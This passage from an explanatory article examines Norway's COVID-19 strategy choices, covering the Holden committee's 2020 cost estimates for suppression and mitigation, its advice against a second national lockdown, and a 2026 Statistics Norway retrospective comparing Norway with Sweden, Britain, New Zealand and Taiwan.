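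The comparison between suppression and mitigation also depended on how long the strict measures had to last. The committee thought suppression might be about as good as mitigation if they lasted only three months. It therefore gave the government the options of switching to mitigation or continuing suppression for perhaps a few weeks to find out whether testing and contact tracing could replace most restrictions.

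The second option is a lockdown with a review. The committee recognized the main danger of this option, which was that a government might keep strict measures for too long in the hope of avoiding a large epidemic. It advised ministers who chose this option to say openly that they were buying time, which would make businesses more willing to find temporary solutions.

### What changed by May

The government continued suppression, and infections kept falling even after kindergartens and the youngest school classes reopened in April. Helsedirektoratet (2020) reported on 28 April that R had been about 0.7 since 15 March. By 21 May hospitals had 41 COVID-19 patients, down from 325 on 1 April.

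The monthly cost fell as well, from 27 billion kroner at the start of April to 14 billion at the start of May. The committee attributed 6 billion of the fall to reopening kindergartens and after-school care, which let parents go back to work, and 2 billion to reopening hairdressers and similar services. The other 5 billion came from people and firms adapting. The committee expected the cost to be about 8 billion by June.

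In its second report, delivered on 22 May, the committee said suppression was clearly the best choice. Norway now seemed able to keep infections low with hygiene, testing, tracing and some distancing, so suppression no longer meant six months of strict measures. The committee also considered a slower form of mitigation, in which only about 13% of Norwegians would have caught the virus by the end of 2023.

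It also left out lasting unemployment, which had been decisive in April, though it acknowledged that a full comparison should include it. The omission probably did not change the main result, because stable suppression now had the smallest loss of output and so would presumably have caused the least lasting unemployment too.

The committee attributed its new estimates to what it had learned about the epidemic and the economy, and to how quickly the government had eased restrictions. Its most useful finding was that Norway could control the virus cheaply, at least in early summer. The fatality rate had little to do with the change of advice.

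### Costs when a strategy fails

The committee estimated what each strategy would cost if it went to plan and if it did not. The figures are for lost output from June 2020 to December 2023, with the committee's middle estimate first and its range in brackets.

| Strategy | Target R, and what goes wrong | Deaths | Cost, billion kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, stable | 0.9 | 171 | 131 (78–184) |
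| Suppression, unstable | 0.9, but R rises to 1.25 each winter and restrictions return | 1,296 | 386 (231–540) |
| Mitigation, stable | 1.15 | 4,487 | 218 (130–306) |
| Mitigation, unstable | 1.15, but R rises to 1.35 in November 2020 and restrictions return | 9,994 | 429 (257–604) |
| Mitigation, unstable with poor immunity | 1.15, but R reaches 1.45, only half of those infected become immune, and only for a year | 11,162 | 442 (264–620) |

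(The Local printed 386 billion for stable mitigation as well, but the committee's figure was 218 billion.)

In the two stable scenarios, suppression looks better than mitigation on every count. But if suppression needs new restrictions every winter, it costs 168 billion kroner more than a mitigation that goes to plan. Each extra death avoided would then cost about 53 million kroner, more than the roughly 35 million at which the finance ministry's guidelines valued a statistical life.

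The choice therefore turns on how likely each strategy is to fail. The committee valued a QALY at 1.5 million kroner. Adding the value of the lives lost to the middle estimates gives a total of 133 billion for stable suppression, 398 billion for unstable suppression, 260 billion for stable mitigation and 521 billion for unstable mitigation. If s is the chance that suppression stays stable and m is the chance that mitigation does, the expected losses are:

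- suppression: 398 − 265s
- mitigation: 521 − 261m

If mitigation were certain to go to plan, suppression would be better only if it had more than a 52% chance of staying stable. That threshold would fall to 32% if mitigation's chance of going to plan were 80%, and to 3% if it were 50%. Mitigation was risky because it meant holding R slightly above 1 for a year without letting it rise to 1.35. The committee could therefore prefer suppression without being at all sure that it would work.

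The cost estimates were rough. The committee had no good way to estimate how much less people would spend when the virus was spreading, so it assumed that total losses at the peak of an unstable mitigation would match those of March, and scaled losses in the other scenarios by their deaths. At the bottom of its range, stable mitigation would cost 130 billion, almost the same as the middle estimate for stable suppression. Forecasts for Sweden gave some support for a lower figure, with output expected to fall 7.2% in the second quarter, compared with 10% in Norway.

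Uncertainty about health losses, by contrast, could weaken the case for mitigation. The totals above leave out the health losses of patients with other illnesses whose treatment hospitals would postpone. The committee valued these losses at 61 billion kroner under unstable suppression and 102 billion under stable mitigation. The second figure is more than twice the value it gave to COVID-19 deaths under stable mitigation. If these losses are included and each death is valued at 35 million kroner, stable mitigation costs about 476 billion and unstable suppression about 492 billion, so mitigation loses most of its advantage. However, the committee thought that extra hospital capacity might prevent the postponements for less than a fifth of these sums.

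### Against a second national lockdown

Holden told The Local that the committee recommended "a much lighter approach" if infections rose again. It advised avoiding a second national lockdown but did not rule one out. Officials would begin with testing, isolation, tracing and quarantine. If that was not enough, they would restrict contact in the places with outbreaks, and they would consider national measures only if local ones failed.

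The main reason was that unstable suppression would cost 255 billion kroner more than stable suppression, so spending heavily on tracing was worthwhile if it made a return to national restrictions less likely. The committee also estimated the cost of individual measures. British ministers had no such estimates when they chose what to reopen in May. In June, limits on culture, sport, pubs and restaurants would still cost about 3.3 billion kroner a month, advice on distance and working from home about 2 billion, and shorter hours in schools and kindergartens 1.6 billion. The committee wanted to end the shorter hours first, because they did not themselves reduce infection and resulted only from shortages of staff and space. It also advised against closing kindergartens and primary schools again, even in a new wave.

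The committee was willing to consider harsher measures than those of March if they covered a small enough area. If a strict curfew reduced output by 20% where it applied, and milder national restrictions reduced it by 5% everywhere, a regional curfew would cost less as long as the region produced less than a quarter of national output. The committee noted that a curfew also harms people in ways that output does not measure, and that the comparison depends on how long each measure has to last.

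It is unclear how much the analysis influenced the government. Ministers published their reopening plan on 7 May, two weeks before the second report, and the committee largely endorsed the plan's order of priorities, which put children first and working life second. Ministers at least had an independent check on their plan while they could still change it.

### Second thoughts about 12 March

Camilla Stoltenberg, the head of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, by then doubted the March decision. She told the broadcaster NRK that Norway might have achieved the same effect by staying open with infection control measures, and that the scientific case for closing schools "was not good enough", according to The Week's *Norway health chief claims coronavirus could have been controlled without lockdown*. Her institute had estimated that R had already fallen to about 1.1 when the measures began.

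If that estimate is right, a further reduction of about 10% would have stopped the growth, and milder measures could well have achieved it. But a faster fall in infections had some value, because Norway planned to rely on tracing, which works best when there are few cases. Officials also calculated the 1.1 afterwards, so on 12 March they did not know that the epidemic had nearly stopped growing.

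### The view from 2026

Six years later, economists at Statistics Norway used outcomes from different countries instead of forecasts in *A cost-benefit assessment of covid-19 strategies* (Bjertnæs, Holmøy and Hammersland, 2026). They took Norway as the example of suppression and assumed that it would have fared much like Sweden under mitigation and much like New Zealand under elimination, with adjustments for its size, industries and borders. They also compared Norway with Britain and Taiwan.

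They compared excess deaths, then measured how far each country's output departed from its earlier trend between 2020 and 2023. The table gives their results in billions of kroner, relative to Norway's actual strategy. A positive number means the alternative did better.

| | Mitigation, as in Sweden | Mitigation, as in Britain | Elimination, as in New Zealand | Elimination, as in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
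| Years of life | −14 | −64 | 56 | 17 |
| Output | 134 | −687 | 155 | 909 |
| Border control | 19 | 19 | −21 | −21 |
| Other effects | −11 | −21 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 129 | −754 | 198 | 908 |

Bjertnæs and colleagues value a life year at 0.7 million kroner, about half the value Holden's committee gave to a QALY. If a life year is valued at 1.4 million instead, Swedish-style mitigation is still 115 billion kroner better than what Norway did, and elimination as in New Zealand is 254 billion better. They conclude that Norway's suppression did worse than either.

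Swedish-style mitigation comes out ahead only because of the 134 billion gain in the output row. Without it, mitigation would be about 5 billion worse than Norway's strategy. Only 33 billion of that gain arose in 2020, and most of the rest in 2021 and 2022. The comparison is therefore much more an assessment of Norway's policy over the whole pandemic than of the closures of March 2020.

It is also hard to know how much of the difference in output came from the strategies. Bjertnæs and colleagues acknowledge that demand for semiconductors lifted Taiwan's economy and that Brexit harmed Britain's. They also class Britain as a mitigation country, even though it turned to suppression in March 2020 and had repeated lockdowns, so the huge loss in their British column is weak evidence of what mitigation would have done to Norway.

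The estimates of health effects are only slightly more stable. Bjertnæs and colleagues calculate that Norway would have lost about 19,500 years of life under Swedish-style mitigation. More than half of that loss comes from people dying earlier in the pandemic than they otherwise would have, and the rest from about 1,350 additional deaths. Bjørnland and colleagues find that Sweden was already doing better than Norway by mid-2022, so the number of additional deaths may depend on the end date and the estimate of normal mortality.

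Some smaller items are little more than guesses. Bjertnæs and colleagues valued ten days of home isolation at 10,000 kroner, a figure they call crude, based on how long a Norwegian who doesn't pay a fine has to spend in prison instead. They also count no difference between strategies in the cost of closed schools, although by their own measure Sweden lost the equivalent of 84 school days and Norway 120. They have some reason to think the cost was small, since Norwegian pupils' national test results in 2020 and 2021 were much the same as before the pandemic.

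Bjertnæs and colleagues also caution that excess deaths can have causes besides the virus, that they leave out support payments and the cost of raising taxes, and that a strategy's success depends on neighbouring countries. This dependence is a particular difficulty for elimination. New Zealand is an island country, while Norway has a long land border with Sweden, where the virus was circulating. Their estimates allow for this with higher border costs, but if infections had still crossed the border, Norway would have faced repeated outbreaks and might have ended up with something like the suppression it actually had.

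### The unemployment that did not last

Bjertnæs and colleagues direct their sharpest criticism at the committee's first report. They write that its preference for mitigation seemed heavily influenced by a "questionable attempt to avoid long-term effects on unemployment". They find no sign of such effects. Norwegian unemployment was 4.1% in December 2019 and 3.6% in December 2023. They also cite a study comparing people employed in February 2020 with people employed in February 2018. After a month, employment was 4 percentage points lower in the 2020 group, but the gap had disappeared by October of the following year.

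This is a serious error in the April analysis, because without the lasting losses its figures for 2020 slightly favoured suppression. The error was understandable, since unemployment had more than quadrupled in two weeks and ordinary recessions do leave lasting damage. But most of the newly unemployed were temporarily laid off and could return to their old jobs, which made this recession different from those on which the committee based its forecast. Generous support may also have helped to prevent the damage, in which case the fear of it was useful.

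The committee also wrongly assumed that mass vaccination would come only in January 2024 and would then end the epidemic. Vaccines arrived about three years earlier, which made it more worthwhile to keep infections low in the meantime. But they did not stop the virus from spreading, and most of Norway's COVID-19 deaths came in 2022. Bjertnæs and colleagues estimate about 10,900 excess deaths in Norway by January 2024, more than eight times the deaths in the committee's unstable suppression scenario.

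### How likely did a vaccine have to be?

In 2020, three of the same Statistics Norway economists and a colleague argued for elimination if an effective vaccine was sufficiently likely within two years, and for mitigation otherwise. Bjertnæs and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2026. This agreement makes the 2020 conclusion more credible, though less so than if the 2026 study had come from a different team.

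In the new version, a successful vaccine ends the excess deaths and economic losses at the start of 2022. If it fails, countries that have kept infections low switch to mitigation and go through what Sweden went through in 2020 and 2021. If p is the chance of success, the expected gains over Norway's suppression, in billions of kroner, are:

- mitigation, as in Sweden: 241.1 − 150.3p
- elimination, as in New Zealand: 177.5 + 9p

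Elimination is better than mitigation when p is above 40%. Valuing a year of life at 1.4 million kroner instead of 0.7 million lowers this threshold to about 23%. Suppression is worse than both for any p, because it restricts daily life more than mitigation without giving people the freedom that New Zealanders had once the virus was gone.

A minister in May 2020 could not have known these numbers, which come from later data, but could have done the same calculation with a rough estimate. A minister who thought a vaccine was more likely than not to arrive within two years would have had good reason to consider elimination. Norway was close to elimination in June, when the virus had almost stopped spreading. Holden's committee did not include elimination among its scenarios, and the commission that later reviewed Norway's response explicitly ruled it out.

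### All or nothing

Holden returned to the subject in 2024 with Rø and Hjort in *Optimal intervention strategies for a new pandemic*. They used a model that divides Norwegians by age and tracks how many are susceptible, infected and recovered. As Bjertnæs and colleagues summarise it, the best policy is usually either to use costly measures at high intensity or not to use them at all. Voluntary caution can replace some measures, but the model does not support relying on it alone.

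One plausible reason is that looser restrictions have to last longer, as in the German calculation of May 2020. Measures that only hold infections steady must stay in place until a vaccine arrives.

Bjertnæs and colleagues see this as support for their finding that the middle strategy did worst, but the two results agree only loosely. Norway's measures in March 2020 were intense. Holden, Rø and Hjort also assume that testing, tracing and quarantine can reduce R by up to 90%, which would make almost any strategy of keeping infections low look easier than it was. They discuss how hard it is politically to sustain strict measures, which matters most for the "all" in "all or nothing".

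Their conclusion conflicts less than it seems to with the gradual steps that Holden's committee recommended in May 2020. Testing and tracing cost little compared with closing workplaces, so a government can use them all the time. The committee's idea of a strict curfew in one region while the rest of the country stays open is also a kind of all-or-nothing policy, applied by region.
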